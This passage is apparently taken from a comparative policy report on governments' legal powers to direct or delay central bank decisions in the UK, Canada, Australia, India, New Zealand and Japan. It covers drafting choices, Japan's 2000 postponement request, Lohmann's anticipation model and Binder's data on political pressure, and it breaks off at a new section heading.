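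Section 11 does not require the Treasurer to publish anything sooner. For weeks, people might see a surprising interest rate decision from the central bank without knowing that the government had ordered it. Investors would misread what the decision meant for future policy, and insiders who knew about the order could profit.

A drafter can avoid both weaknesses by requiring the government to publish the direction, its reasons and the central bank's statement together, before the direction takes effect. If the law followed Australia's order of events, all three documents would be ready by then, so the requirement would delay the direction by hours at most.

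### Parliamentary control

Neither country requires parliament to approve a direction. Canada's minister must lay it before Parliament within 15 days or, if Parliament is not sitting, within the first 15 days on which either House sits again. Canada's Parliament did not sit between Christmas 2024 and 26 May 2025, because the government prorogued it and then called an election. A directive issued in January 2025 could have run for four months and ended before any member of Parliament could question a minister about it in the House, although the public could have read it in the Gazette.

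Leaving out the vote lets the government act quickly and makes clear that it alone is responsible. Opposition parties can still attack a direction in debate, and a government that loses the confidence of the lower house will fall. In a parliamentary system the government usually has a majority in that house, and its members would probably approve the direction anyway.

The Coyne affair only partly supports that argument. The House of Commons passed the bill against Coyne, but the Senate stopped it. A vote in an upper house that the government does not control is therefore a much stronger check than a vote in the lower house. In Canada, however, it would allow unelected senators to keep an unelected governor's policy in place. Australia's senators are elected, and the government often lacks a majority among them, so a Senate vote there would be a serious obstacle with more democratic legitimacy.

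### Duration

A Canadian directive must apply for "a specified period", but the Act sets no maximum, so the minister could specify six years. An Australian order needs no end date, and it can require the board to keep following it while it remains in operation.

An end date matters most when nobody acts. In the UK, a direction ends after three months at the latest and the Bank of England automatically regains its powers. In Australia, an order with no end date would continue until a government revoked it. That decision might fall to ministers elected later who had never wanted the order but worried about how ending it would affect mortgages, so a temporary override could become the normal way of setting policy.

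A short limit also has a drawback. Interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect on inflation, so a government with a good reason to change course might achieve little in three months. That supports a longer limit or a clear rule on renewal, but not removing the limit. Canada's requirement to name a period is worth copying in either case, because it lets households and investors plan for when the central bank regains control.

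### Four options for Canada

In a November 2025 paper for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, Kronick and colleagues consider four options for protecting Canada against a rogue government without leaving it helpless against a rogue governor.

Canada could leave section 14 unchanged. Ministers could still step in if the Bank persistently failed to meet its goals, but they could also demand whatever suited them politically.

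Canada could repeal the directive and rely on the fact that the governor holds office "during good behaviour". Kronick and colleagues object that such a dismissal could lead to a long legal fight. More basically, setting interest rates too high is a mistake, not misbehaviour, so the government might well lose. The Act lets the cabinet remove the Bank's directors for cause but has no matching provision for the governor. Repeal would therefore put Canada back roughly where it was in 1961, when ministers who disliked a policy tried to remove the governor responsible for it.

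The law could also allow a directive only after the Bank has missed its inflation target for some time and the governor has explained why in writing. According to the paper, Parliament would have to add the target to the Act. The condition also would not limit what ministers could order. In September 2023, inflation had been above target for more than two years, and three provincial premiers were publicly opposing further rate rises. A federal minister who agreed with them could have cited the missed target to justify ordering a rate cut, which would probably have pushed inflation further from the target. The condition makes sense only if the law also requires the directive to bring inflation back towards the target.

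Kronick and colleagues prefer to keep the directive power but require the Minister of Finance to present any directive to Parliament as a motion before issuing it. The opposition could question the minister, and investors could react before the directive took effect. If investors expected it to cause inflation, they would demand higher interest rates on government bonds. The government's borrowing costs would then start to rise while it could still drop the plan.

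A motion would be quick enough for an ordinary dispute about interest rates. The Bank of Canada announces rate decisions on eight fixed dates a year, usually six or seven weeks apart. The House of Commons normally requires 48 hours' notice of a motion, and a government with a majority can cut the debate short. Interest rate changes take so long to work that a week's delay would make little difference to inflation or jobs.

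In a financial crisis, a week could be far too long to wait. Ministers would need a directive only if the Bank refused to do what they thought urgent. That is unlikely, since central banks are usually keen to act in a panic, but an override power exists for unlikely cases. The debate would also make the crisis worse if investors spent the week guessing who would set interest rates afterwards.

The proposal would work worst when Parliament is not sitting. Under a strict version, no minister could have issued a directive during the five months before 26 May 2025, even though the United States was imposing tariffs on Canadian goods. Kronick and colleagues acknowledge that Canada would have to decide what happens when Parliament is not sitting. Making the power unavailable during an election campaign has some merit, because the temptation to cut rates is greatest then, but a real emergency could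 also happen during a campaign.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the Commons would have to pass the motion. Its conclusion would allow a directive once the minister had presented it in the House, perhaps even if the government lost the vote. A drafter would need to decide this explicitly, because a minority government would need another party's support if the motion had to pass, while otherwise the proposal would require only a debate.

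A better version would require a prior vote in normal times but let the minister act first in an emergency. An emergency directive would lapse after, say, seven days unless the Commons approved it, and the minister could not issue another on the same subject without a vote. Ministers would be tempted to call every dispute urgent, but that would gain them only a week. Markets would still get advance warning in disputes that can wait, but not in a crisis, when a warning is most likely to cause panic.

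### The 2026 renewal of the inflation target

Kronick and colleagues hoped that Canada would discuss these changes when it renewed its inflation target in 2026. The government and the Bank of Canada (2026) announced the renewal on 5 November and agreed in their joint statement that monetary policy best promotes Canadians' well-being by keeping inflation low, stable and predictable. The target stays at 2%, the middle of a 1% to 3% range, from January 2027 to December 2031.

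The renewal could not have changed section 14, because only Parliament can amend the Act. The directive does not seem to have been a priority in the review. The Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada's monetary policy framework* lists the main issues its researchers examined as monetary policy in a world with more shocks, the measurement of underlying inflation, and housing. The government does put the target agreement before Parliament, as the Senate of Canada notes. So under Canadian law and practice, members of Parliament see the Bank's goal every five years but do not vote on a directive that could set it aside.

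Parliament may still change the Act for other reasons. The Minister of Justice's published text, current to 28 April 2026, includes section 14 in full and gives June 2024 as the date of the last amendments. Another 2026 measure, according to the Government of Canada, amends the Act to deal with how the Bank recovers its costs. The *Budget 2026 Implementation Act, No. 1*, a bill at first reading, has two divisions that would amend the Act, one on payment service providers and one headed only "Bank of Canada Act". Anyone planning to rely on section 14 should first check the clauses in the second division.

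### The four clauses compared

India's power, in section 7 of the Reserve Bank of India Act 1934, has the fewest conditions of the four. It resembles the power the UK gave its Treasury in 1946.

| Choice | UK, section 19 | Canada, section 14 | Australia, section 11 | India, section 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Treasury is satisfied that the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require a direction | Difference of opinion on monetary policy, despite regular consultation | Difference of opinion on whether a policy is to the people's greatest advantage, after an attempt to agree | Government considers a direction necessary in the public interest |
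| Who decides | Treasury, after consulting the Governor | Minister of Finance, after consulting the governor and with cabinet approval | Governor-General, on the advice of ministers, after the Treasurer's recommendation | Central government, after consulting the governor |
| Central bank's formal say | Consultation | Consultation | Statement that goes to Parliament | Consultation |
| Content | Monetary policy; no duty to be specific | Monetary policy, in specific terms | Any policy of the Bank's boards; no duty to be specific | Any directions to the Bank |
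| Government must accept responsibility | No | No | Yes | No |
| Publication | Order is a public legal document | Immediately, in the Canada Gazette | No date earlier than the deadline for laying papers before Parliament | No requirement |
| Parliament | Order lapses after 28 days, not counting long breaks, unless both Houses approve it | Minister lays the directive within 15 days, or within 15 sitting days after a break; no vote | Treasurer lays the order and both sides' statements within 15 sitting days; no vote | No role |
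| Duration | Three months at most | Any period that the directive specifies | No limit | No limit |

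## Weaker powers: delays, requests to reconsider and temporary changes of goal

A minister in Britain, Canada, Australia or India can, at least on paper, end up choosing the interest rate. A legislature that thinks this goes too far can give ministers a weaker power. New Zealand lets the government temporarily change the central bank's goal, but the bank still sets the interest rate. The government can also give the bank directions, which the bank can refuse until ministers take a more public step. Japan's ministers can only ask the central bank to wait. They did so in August 2000, and the bank voted against the request. Less than seven months later, it began to reverse the decision they had asked it to delay.

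### New Zealand's temporary change of goal

Section 125 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* allows the government to give the central bank a different economic objective for up to 12 months. The normal objective is stable prices over the medium term. The Governor-General makes the order on the minister's advice, and the order can replace price stability or add another goal to it. The Act's notes trace the power to section 12 of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989. Parliament kept the power even though, according to the New Zealand Treasury's *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2020), the new law replaced everything in the old one about the bank's governance and central banking powers.

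Suppose New Zealand is in a recession, inflation is 3%, and the minister thinks the bank's monetary policy committee worries too much about prices. A Canadian minister could order a rate cut. The New Zealand minister could obtain an order making high employment a second goal for a year, but must first consider whether to amend the remit, which can set out how the committee should weigh two goals. The committee then chooses the interest rate. If it thinks a cut would do little for jobs or would soon need reversing, it can lawfully leave the rate unchanged.

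The minister therefore can't be sure of getting the cut, but it is fairly clear that the minister is responsible for the new goal and the committee for the rate it picks to meet it. The bank must publish a report at least four times a year on how the committee intends to meet its objectives and why.

Unlike a British order, which can leave the central bank without a statutory goal, a New Zealand order always sets one. The committee must disregard price stability only if the order requires this.

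The Act's weak point is that it does not define "economic objective", which leaves the line between setting a goal and giving a direction unclear. An order to keep the New Zealand dollar at 60 US cents would name a goal but leave the committee almost no choice, because it would have to set whatever interest rate held the currency there. An order to "maintain a policy rate of 2%" would in effect be a direction. A court might well decide that an interest rate is a means and not an objective, but the Act offers little guidance on this. A drafter could settle the point by providing that an order may not fix the level of any interest rate or the size of any purchase.

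Section 125 does not require an emergency, a disagreement with the bank or any other trigger before the minister can use it. The Act elsewhere requires ministers to consult the bank before giving it a direction, but here the Governor-General, not a minister, makes the order. On a literal reading, the government could therefore change the goal without talking to the bank first.

New Zealand's Parliament also has a weaker role than the UK's. A New Zealand order stands unless the House of Representatives, the country's only chamber, disallows it, whereas a UK order lapses unless Parliament approves it.

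Interest rates work slowly, so a 12-month period suits them better than Britain's three months. The order ends automatically, but the government can extend it any number of times, by up to 12 months each time, if it acts before the current period ends. A "temporary" goal could therefore last for many years. But each extension is a new legal instrument that the government must publish and the House can disallow, so ministers would have to defend the policy every year.

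New Zealand governments have changed the goal more than once in recent years, but they did it by passing ordinary laws. An Act of 2018 added maximum sustainable employment to price stability. Another removed it on 20 December 2023, less than a month after a new government took office. Both governments wanted a lasting change, and a one-year order is poorly suited to that. The speed of the second change also suggests that section 125 saves little time in a country with one chamber and a government majority. Such a power would be more useful where a bill must also pass a hostile upper house, as in Canada in 1961.

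### A direction that the bank can refuse

A more unusual power in section 134 of the same Act lets the minister direct the Reserve Bank to buy or sell foreign currency in order to influence the exchange rate. The next step depends on whether the bank thinks the direction conflicts with its other duties.

| The bank's view of the direction | What the bank may do | What the minister must then do |
|---|---|---|
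| It fits both price stability and the remit | It must comply | Nothing |
| It fits price stability but not the detailed objectives in the remit | Notify the minister that it cannot meet those objectives as well | Amend the remit within a month, or withdraw the direction |
| It conflicts with price stability | Notify the minister that it does not propose to comply | Obtain an order changing the bank's goal, or give up |

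If exporters complain about a strong currency, the minister might direct the bank to sell New Zealand dollars. A weaker currency makes imports more expensive, so the bank may conclude that the sales would be inconsistent with stable prices. It can then refuse, as long as the monetary policy committee approves. The minister can override the refusal only by having the Governor-General order the bank to pursue a goal that is consistent with a weaker currency. The government would have to publish that order and present it to the House.

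New Zealand's bank may refuse if it "considers" that the direction conflicts with its goal, whereas British law leaves the equivalent judgment to the Treasury. New Zealand's arrangement protects the bank from having to work against its own goal in silence. But the bank doesn't make the final decision, so an obstinate committee can only delay the government.

Secrecy is the main risk. The minister may delay publishing a currency direction if publishing it would make it harder for the bank to carry out. This is reasonable, since traders who knew the bank's plans could profit from them. The minister must reconsider the delay at least once every 12 months. But the sections that allow the bank to refuse do not require anyone to publish the refusal, so if the minister backed down, the public might never hear of the dispute. That makes it easier for a minister to retreat without embarrassment, but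 it also hides an attempt to push the bank away from its goal. A drafter might therefore require publication after a few months.

New Zealand's government also receives any gains the bank makes from dealing under a direction and covers any losses, whereas Australia makes ministers state that they accept responsibility. The New Zealand arrangement works for currency trading because accountants can calculate the loss, but nobody could calculate the loss from an interest rate that ministers had set too low.

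A legislature can weaken a direction further by requiring the bank only to "have regard to" it. In New Zealand, the minister could once direct the Reserve Bank to have regard to government policies. The New Zealand Treasury explains that the 2021 reform replaced this power with a published remit on financial regulation. The bank's board must have regard to the remit, which does not extend to operational decisions or to decisions about a particular firm. A board that properly considers a direction or remit of this kind and then rejects it has obeyed the law, so ministers who want a particular result should not rely on this wording.

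Parliament also needs to check that a modest power in one part of a law does not become a strong one when combined with another provision. New Zealand's minister can give the bank directions about its minimum capital and its management of financial risk. Under section 121, the bank need not carry out a monetary policy to the extent that its board thinks this would breach a direction under section 208, which is in the part of the Act on those matters. A minister who disliked large bond purchases might be able to obstruct them by tightening the limits on risk, without publicly changing the goal.

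### Japan's right to ask for a delay

Japanese ministers cannot change the interest rate, but they can attend the meeting that sets it. The Bank of Japan's Policy Board has nine members: the governor, two deputy governors and six others. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *日本銀行金融政策決定会合の議事録について*, a paper on the Board's records, the finance minister and the minister for economic and fiscal policy may attend when necessary or send officials. They can state opinions, submit proposals and ask the Board to postpone a vote, but only the Board's members can vote.

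The Board also decides whether to grant a postponement, as The Japan Times' *Finance chief may fight interest rate hike* (2000) explained. This makes the right weaker than a suspensive veto, which lets its holder delay a decision for a fixed time but not replace it. A Japanese minister cannot hold up a rate rise alone, and has to persuade a majority of the Board when it is about to vote for the rise.

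These rights come from a law that took effect in April 1998. It replaced a wartime statute from 1942, under which the Bank of Japan's sole mission was to achieve the aims of the state (Harui 2017, *中央銀行の独立性*). The new law made the bank independent and gave ministers a formal way to object. During the same decade, European Union countries were strengthening the independence of their own central banks in preparation for the euro.

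### How the government used it in August 2000

The Bank of Japan had held its main interest rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, close to zero since February 1999. It had promised to keep the rate there until it could see an end to worries about deflation (a general fall in prices). In the spring of 2000 the economy seemed to be recovering, and the Board began to discuss raising the rate.

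*デフレの発生と金融政策*, a history from ESRI, the research institute of Japan's Cabinet Office, describes how the argument became public. In a debate between party leaders on 12 June, Prime Minister Yoshiro Mori called for zero rates to continue. Two days later the bank's governor, Masaru Hayami, told a press conference that zero rates were an emergency measure and should not continue. At the Board's meeting on 17 July, the Finance Ministry's official argued that it was too early to judge the recovery.

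The Board did wait in July, though the government had made no formal request. The Sogo department store group was in serious trouble, and several members feared that a rate rise would add to the shock. Web Japan reports that the Board also wanted firmer evidence on jobs and household income. New figures then showed that unemployment had fallen for a second month and that summer bonuses had risen for the first time in four years.

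By August the bank and the government were applying much the same test. Deputy Governor Yamaguchi said in a speech on 4 August, which the BIS reproduced, that deflationary worries would be over once the bank was confident that private demand was leading the recovery, but ministers doubted that it was. On 9 August Mori again urged the bank to keep its policy loose, and the finance minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, left open the possibility of a formal request.

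The Board met on 11 August. Most members thought that rising profits and business investment were enough. Household spending was still flat, but one member argued that this was normal, because firms use higher profits first to repay debt and rebuild reserves, then to invest and pay dividends, and last to raise wages. A more cautious member calculated that, given the economy's spare capacity, the right interest rate was slightly negative or barely above zero.

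Government officials were not convinced that profits would reach households. The Finance Ministry's representative said that the job market remained difficult and that nobody could yet tell whether the rise in investment would last. The Economic Planning Agency's representative said it was too early to end zero interest rates. ESRI, which quotes the Board's minutes, describes these statements as unusually strong.

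The governor then proposed raising the overnight rate to about 0.25%. The two government representatives responded with a motion under Article 19, paragraph 2, of the Bank of Japan Act to postpone the vote until the next meeting. No government had used this right before. The Board rejected the motion by eight votes to one and passed the rate rise by seven to two.

*A 25-Year Chronology of Monetary Policy Meetings* (Nakajima, Sekine and colleagues, 2025) compiles the Board's later votes, which show how quickly the Board abandoned the policy.

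| Meeting | Decision on the overnight rate | Vote | Members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2000 | Keep it near zero | 7–2 | Nakahara, Shinozuka |
| 11 August 2000 | Raise it to 0.25% | 7–2 | Nakahara, Ueda |
| 14 September 2000 | Keep it at 0.25% | 8–1 | Nakahara |
| 9 February 2001 | Keep it at 0.25% | 6–3 | Nakahara, Ueda, Taya |
| 28 February 2001 | Cut it to 0.15% | 7–2 | Nakahara, Shinozuka |
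| 19 March 2001 | Target the quantity of money that banks hold at the Bank of Japan instead, which took the rate back to about zero | 8–1 | Shinozuka |

Share prices fell in October 2000, and by December the bank's own business survey had stopped improving. In February 2001 the government announced that output had shrunk at an annual rate of 2.4% in July to September, the quarter in which the Board had raised rates. The economist Takatoshi Ito concludes that the rate rise was a mistake, because a recession began only two months later. ESRI is less critical, noting that the Board had no previous experience of zero interest rates. Kazuo Ueda, who voted against the rise because he wanted to wait a little longer, became governor of the bank in 2023.

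### Whether a delay would have helped

The government turned out to be right about the recovery, but that does not mean the Board should have granted its request. The next meeting was on 14 September, 34 days later. There were few signs of trouble before then, and the Nikkei share index climbed back above 17,000 in late August. The worst news came between October and February. Ueda, one of the two opponents of the rise, voted in September to keep the rate at 0.25%. His vote suggests that the Board would probably have raised the rate in September if it had waited, although accepting a rise that has already happened is easier than voting for one.

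A suspensive veto lasting until the next meeting would have had the same problem. It would also have done little direct harm. A 34-day delay would have saved someone with a 10 million yen loan tied to the overnight rate about 2,300 yen, or some $20 at the time. A short delay is useful when important information is about to arrive, such as the outcome of a bank rescue or a government budget. If ministers expect the evidence to take half a year, they need a longer delay or a different power.

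Delay also can't bring about a change, only hold one up. After August 2000, the Japanese government's problem was that the Board kept the rate at 0.25%, by eight votes to one at seven meetings in a row from September to January. Fujiwara (2004), in *日本銀行政策決定会合と金融政策の効率性*, a study of the Board's voting, argues that majority decisions by members with conflicting views can lean too far towards the status quo, and finds a considerable likelihood that this happened between August 2000 and February 2001. A right to postpone votes can't correct that kind of mistake and could make it worse. The government's other right, to submit proposals, fits the case better, because its officials could have put a rate cut to the vote.

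### What the formal request achieved

The request did not change the interest rate, and neither had two months of public pressure. Private persuasion might also have failed, but it would have left much less of a record.

In a formal motion, the government has to specify which decision it objects to and how long it wants the Board to wait. Mori's comments were far vaguer. On 9 August he said he hoped the bank would "pay due attention" to the recovery, which committed him to nothing. Two days later his government had taken a definite position that could turn out to be right or wrong.

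The motion meant that the members had to vote not only on the rate but also on whether to wait a month, as the elected government had asked, and eight of them voted against waiting. Article 20 of the Act requires the bank to publish a summary of each meeting, and this one appeared on 20 September. The summary does not name speakers, but the bank releases a full record with names after ten years. When the bank reversed its policy in early 2001, it was already on the public record that the government had argued for waiting and that the Board had heard the argument.

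The government may also have lost support by making the motion. Two members voted against the rate rise, but only one voted for the delay, so at least one member who opposed the rise also refused the government's request. The votes don't show why, but ESRI observes that the first members to serve under the 1998 law were bound to be especially conscious of the bank's independence. Such a member could agree with ministers about the economy and still not want to be seen obeying them. If that was the reason, ministers might have had a better chance of winning that vote by talking to the member privately.

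A Japan Times commentary published ten days later, *Welcome end to the zero rate policy* (2000), blamed the government for poor communication and argued that it should have demanded the postponement in person at the meeting instead of leaving this to officials. A minister's presence would have made the request more visible, but it seems unlikely to have won four more votes from a Board that had been preparing the rise since spring.

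The Japanese government still uses the mildest of its rights, the right to speak at the central bank's Board meetings. According to Adnkronos' *BOJ Board Split over JGB Buying at June Meeting* (2026), a Cabinet Office representative at the June 2026 meeting urged the bank to take "appropriate action for market stability" in its purchases of government bonds. The Board voted seven to one to stop reducing those purchases from April 2027. Members had their own reasons, including a fear that private investors could not buy the bonds quickly enough, so the vote is poor evidence of the government's influence. Some members wanted the bank to make clear that it was not acting to help finance the government. A formal right to speak creates the suspicion that it was, even when the bank would have made the same decision anyway, though the published minutes at least let outsiders see what the government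 asked for.

### Notice before a decision

Ministers can't object in time if they first hear of a decision when it is announced, so a legislature could require the central bank to notify them of planned changes, whether or not it gives them any further power. On 9 August 2000, the board of Norway's central bank considered raising its main interest rate by half a percentage point. Before the board discussed the proposal, it learned that the bank had already submitted the matter to the Ministry of Finance (Norges Bank 2000).

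Advance notice alone leaves the decision with the bank, but it lets ministers argue before members have committed themselves in public. It also lets ministers apply the private pressure that a formal power is supposed to replace. Japan's procedure handles this better, because the government's representatives make their case to the whole Board in a meeting with published minutes. A legislature that wants ministers to have advance notice could require them to reply in writing and the bank to publish the reply with its decision. Each extra person who knows about a rate change before the markets do could also leak it or trade on it. A notice period of hours would limit that risk, but ministers would then have little time to do more than register an objection.

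## Why these powers are almost never used

Ministers who have never overruled their central bank may still have influenced it. A bank that expects to be overruled can avoid it by moving part of the way towards the policy ministers want. Outsiders would then see no override and perhaps no dispute. The anticipation effect is the change a body makes to its decisions to avoid an override. If it is large, central banks subject to override powers are less independent than their record suggests. But ministers may also hold back for reasons that leave the bank free to set policy as it likes.

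### How an unused threat can change policy

Susanne Lohmann set out the logic in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (American Economic Review, 1992). In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker. Using that power would harm the government in some way, such as through bad headlines or a fall in the currency. After a shock hits the economy, the bank chooses its policy, and the government either goes along with it or accepts the harm and imposes its own.

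A simplified version with invented numbers shows what happens. Suppose a jump in energy prices would push output ε points below normal if the bank allowed no inflation, and each point of inflation that the bank allows wins back one point of output. The government and the bank each want to minimise

π² + w(π − ε)²

where π is inflation and w is the weight on lost output. The government's weight is 1 and the bank's is 0.25. Overriding the bank costs the government 0.72, in the same units as the loss.

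The inflation rate that minimises this loss is wε/(1 + w), which is 0.5ε for the government and 0.2ε for the bank. After a shock of 4, the government would prefer inflation of 2% and the bank 0.8%.

Any other inflation rate leaves the government worse off than its ideal by 2(π − 0.5ε)². If the bank chooses the rate it likes best, that loss is 0.18ε². The government gains from an override only if 0.18ε² is more than 0.72, which requires a shock larger than 2.

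The bank therefore acts freely for shocks up to 2. Ministers would prefer more inflation and output, but the difference is too small to justify an override.

For larger shocks, the bank would provoke an override if it followed its own preference. It does better to choose the lowest inflation rate that ministers will accept, which is 0.6 points below the rate they want. After a shock of 4, it sets 1.4%, and its loss is 3.65, compared with 5 if ministers imposed 2%. The government's loss, including any from the override itself, is 8.72 whether it accepts 1.4% or overrides the bank, so it gains nothing by overriding.

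| Shock | Bank's preferred inflation | Government's preferred inflation | Inflation the bank sets | Change due to the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | None |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.4% | None |
| 3 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.3 points |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.6 points |
| 6 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2 points |

The government does not override the bank in any row of the table. Yet after a shock of 4, the threat of an override alone moves inflation halfway from the bank's preferred rate to the government's.

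The amount the government would lose by overriding the bank affects how far the bank gives way to the government, but not how often the government uses its power. If that loss fell to 0.18, the bank would start to give way at a shock of 1 and would set inflation at 1.7% after a shock of 4. If the loss rose to 2.88, the bank could set the 0.8% it wanted after the same shock. The government would issue no directions in either case, so counting them would not show the difference in the bank's independence.

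### What the full model adds

In this example the government has no reason to delegate, because it could set inflation itself and do better after every shock. Lohmann's full model also gives the government an output goal above the natural level, which creates the inflation problem that Barro and Gordon described. An inflation-averse bank reduces that problem, and the government's option to override the bank forces it to do more to stabilize output after extreme shocks, when its aversion to inflation is most harmful.

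An override that was easy to use would undo much of the benefit of delegation, because the bank would have to give way more often and people would expect higher inflation. The best override is therefore difficult to use, but not so difficult that the bank can ignore the threat of it. A drafter cannot calculate the right level of difficulty, but many of the choices in an override clause affect it. For example, requiring a vote in parliament makes the override harder to use, while letting the government act in secret makes it easier.

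The prediction that governments never use the power depends on the bank knowing exactly what ministers want and what penalty they would face for an override. Suppose the bank believes the penalty is 0.72, but a minister with a large majority thinks it is only 0.18. After a shock of 4, the bank sets inflation at 1.4%. The minister overrides the bank because the gain from doing so is 0.72, which is more than the 0.18 penalty. A direction can thus result from a misjudgment, or from a minister who wants a public fight. India's government took the first steps toward issuing a direction in 2018.

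The regular consultation that Canadian law requires makes such misjudgments less likely. It also helps the governor learn more precisely how far the Bank would have to change its policy to avoid a directive. Frequent consultation may therefore help explain a long run of years without a directive, and the government could have had a great deal of influence over the Bank in those years or very little.

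The model does not depend on a formal power to direct the bank either. In the working-paper abstract, the government can dismiss the central banker. Any costly threat could have the same effect, including a threat to change the law. A central bank may give way to ministers even in a country without an override power, so evidence that a bank gives way does not by itself show that an override power caused it.

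### Other reasons to hold back

A minister who issues a direction becomes responsible for the interest rate. Australia requires the Treasurer to say so formally, but if prices rose after a government in any country had publicly overruled its central bank, voters would probably blame the government. This should deter ministers less just before an election, because borrowers notice a rate cut within weeks and most of the inflation comes later.

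Ministers may also leave the override unused because a strict central bank helps them win re-election. *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank* (Dziuda and Pflueger, 2026) models voters who judge a government's competence by unemployment and inflation, and re-elect it only if they expect it to do better than an unknown challenger. In the model, an inflation-averse central bank raises the government's chance of re-election, so governments prefer a bank that is more averse to inflation than would be best for society.

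Fear of investors' reaction could also deter ministers, since a falling currency and more expensive long-term borrowing could cancel much of the benefit of a lower central bank rate.

A Canadian minister who issued a directive would also have to expect the governor to resign, which may help explain why none has done so since Parliament created the power in 1967. The prospect of resignation is unlikely to explain why such powers are rarely used in general, because Australian governments have been just as reluctant, even though Australia's procedure lets the board object in writing and stay.

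Strict triggers also explain only some of the cases. They could explain the British record, since few events in the past 28 years would count as extreme economic circumstances. But Canada and Australia require only a difference of opinion between the government and the central bank, which must have arisen many times.

But perhaps most of those differences were small. The governments of all three countries set the inflation target or agree it with the bank, which settles in advance the question most likely to cause a serious conflict. Ministers and central bankers who both want 2% inflation can still disagree about a quarter-point rise in interest rates, but few ministers would start a constitutional dispute over that.

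Ministers may also have easier ways to get what they want. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They recorded each governor's ties to the government, collected press coverage of the appointment, and asked economists in each country how politically independent the new governor seemed. Of the 587 economists they contacted, 262 replied.

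Ioannidou and colleagues found that governments did not appoint more independent governors after passing legal reforms intended to have that effect. Where the central bank had gained the freedom to set monetary policy, reforms meant to protect governors from politics were associated with more political appointments. They call this a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one means of control make more use of another. The effect was weaker in countries joining the European Union or receiving IMF support, where outsiders were watching.

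A government that can replace the central bank governor every year or so has little need for a power of direction. In Turkey, during President Erdoğan's dispute with the central bank over interest rates, one governor lasted from July 2019 to November 2020 and the next until March 2021. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* cites case studies from many countries in which governments gained influence over monetary policy by dismissing governors early.

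### How to tell the explanations apart

Public blame, a market reaction and a governor's resignation all deter ministers from using an override, so they can operate alongside the anticipation effect. In Lohmann's model, the strength of these deterrents determines how much the bank has to accommodate ministers. The bank can ignore ministers if the deterrents are very strong, but it gives way in serious disagreements if they are modest. The other explanations, including a strict trigger and easy substitutes, can also be true at the same time, but each would leave different evidence.

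| Possible reason for non-use | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The bank bends first | The bank departs from its staff's advice in the direction ministers want, mainly when the disagreement is large |
| Ministers fear public blame | Governments use powers that they can exercise in secret more often than public ones |
| Ministers fear investors | Bond yields rise and the currency falls when a direction becomes more likely |
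| The governor would resign | Governments issue more directions where governors are free to stay |
| The trigger is too strict | Governments issue more directions where a difference of opinion is enough |
| Ministers have easier methods | Political appointments and private pressure are more common where directions are harder to issue |
| Ministers like the bank's policy | Ministers rarely complain, even in private, and appoint governors who dislike inflation |

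The best evidence on the anticipation effect would come from inside the bank. Suppose the staff recommended a half-point rate rise, the governor learned that the finance minister was furious, and the committee then settled on a quarter point. That would suggest that the committee had yielded to political pressure, especially if members' private notes mentioned the override power. Published forecasts are less helpful because they don't show why a bank accepts above-target inflation for two years. It may be avoiding a fight with ministers, or it may think that a faster return to target would put too many people out of work.

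A change in the law could also provide a test, if nothing else changed at the same time. But in the UK, Parliament narrowed the Treasury's power of direction in the same 1998 reform that moved interest rate decisions to the Bank of England, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

Andrew Bailey told the House of Lords committee that nobody had discussed the override with him during the pandemic. His statement rules out an explicit threat, but such denials don't show that the power had no influence, because a governor who has read the Act already knows it exists.

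### How often governments press central banks

*Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder 2021) contains the broadest record of such pressure, covering 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. The economist Carola Binder compiled it from the regular country reports of two research firms, the Economist Intelligence Unit and Business Monitor International. These firms try to give each economy equal attention, so a central bank does not appear to face more pressure just because more journalists write about it.

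A guest post on the blog Econbrowser, also titled *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, explains the coding. For each bank in each quarter, Binder recorded whether the reports mentioned no pressure, pressure the bank was resisting, or pressure it was giving in to, and whether the government wanted easier or tighter policy.

About 39% of the banks faced reported pressure at least once between 2010 and early 2019, and more than 90% of the pressure was for easier policy. This is some evidence against the idea that governments like having a strict central bank. However, a government could sincerely want such a bank when it appoints a governor and then regret the choice when interest rates rise, which would be another case of time inconsistency.

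*De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (Binder, 2024) extends the data to the third quarter of 2019. In an average quarter, 6% of the banks faced reported pressure, with a peak of 14% in the first quarter of 2019. Pressure was less common in highly democratic countries and in those with strong checks and balances, and more common under nationalist leaders.

Legal independence made almost no difference to how often governments applied pressure. Turkey's central bank ranked around the 90th percentile for legal independence, yet it faced pressure in 60% of the quarters. In lower-income countries, stronger legal protection was associated with slightly less pressure. The index of legal independence combines many features of central bank law, so we cannot tell from these results whether an override power in particular increases or reduces informal pressure. Binder's dataset is public,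 so a researcher could add which countries have an override power and directly test Skinner and Salib's suggestion that a formal power can protect independence, although few countries have one.

Governments can combine several substitutes for these powers, as Argentina's did. In 2010 it began using the central bank's excess reserves to pay for public spending. The governor, Martín Redrado, resigned, and his successor was more compliant. In 2012 a new law gave the bank more goals and allowed the government to borrow more of its reserves. Binder's data record pressure on the bank in each year from 2010 to 2012.

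Binder also found that inflation tended to rise after an episode of pressure, even when the bank reportedly resisted. Binder suggests that people may have expected the bank to give in later. But governments are most likely to complain when the central bank is raising interest rates, and banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so some of the later inflation might have come without any pressure.

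The data probably miss the most successful influence. If a minister persuaded a governor in private, the country reports might not mention it. If the bank did what the minister wanted without being asked, there would be no pressure for the reports to record. A country could therefore appear free of pressure in the data either because its central bank was independent or because it was obedient.

### What investors expect pressure to achieve

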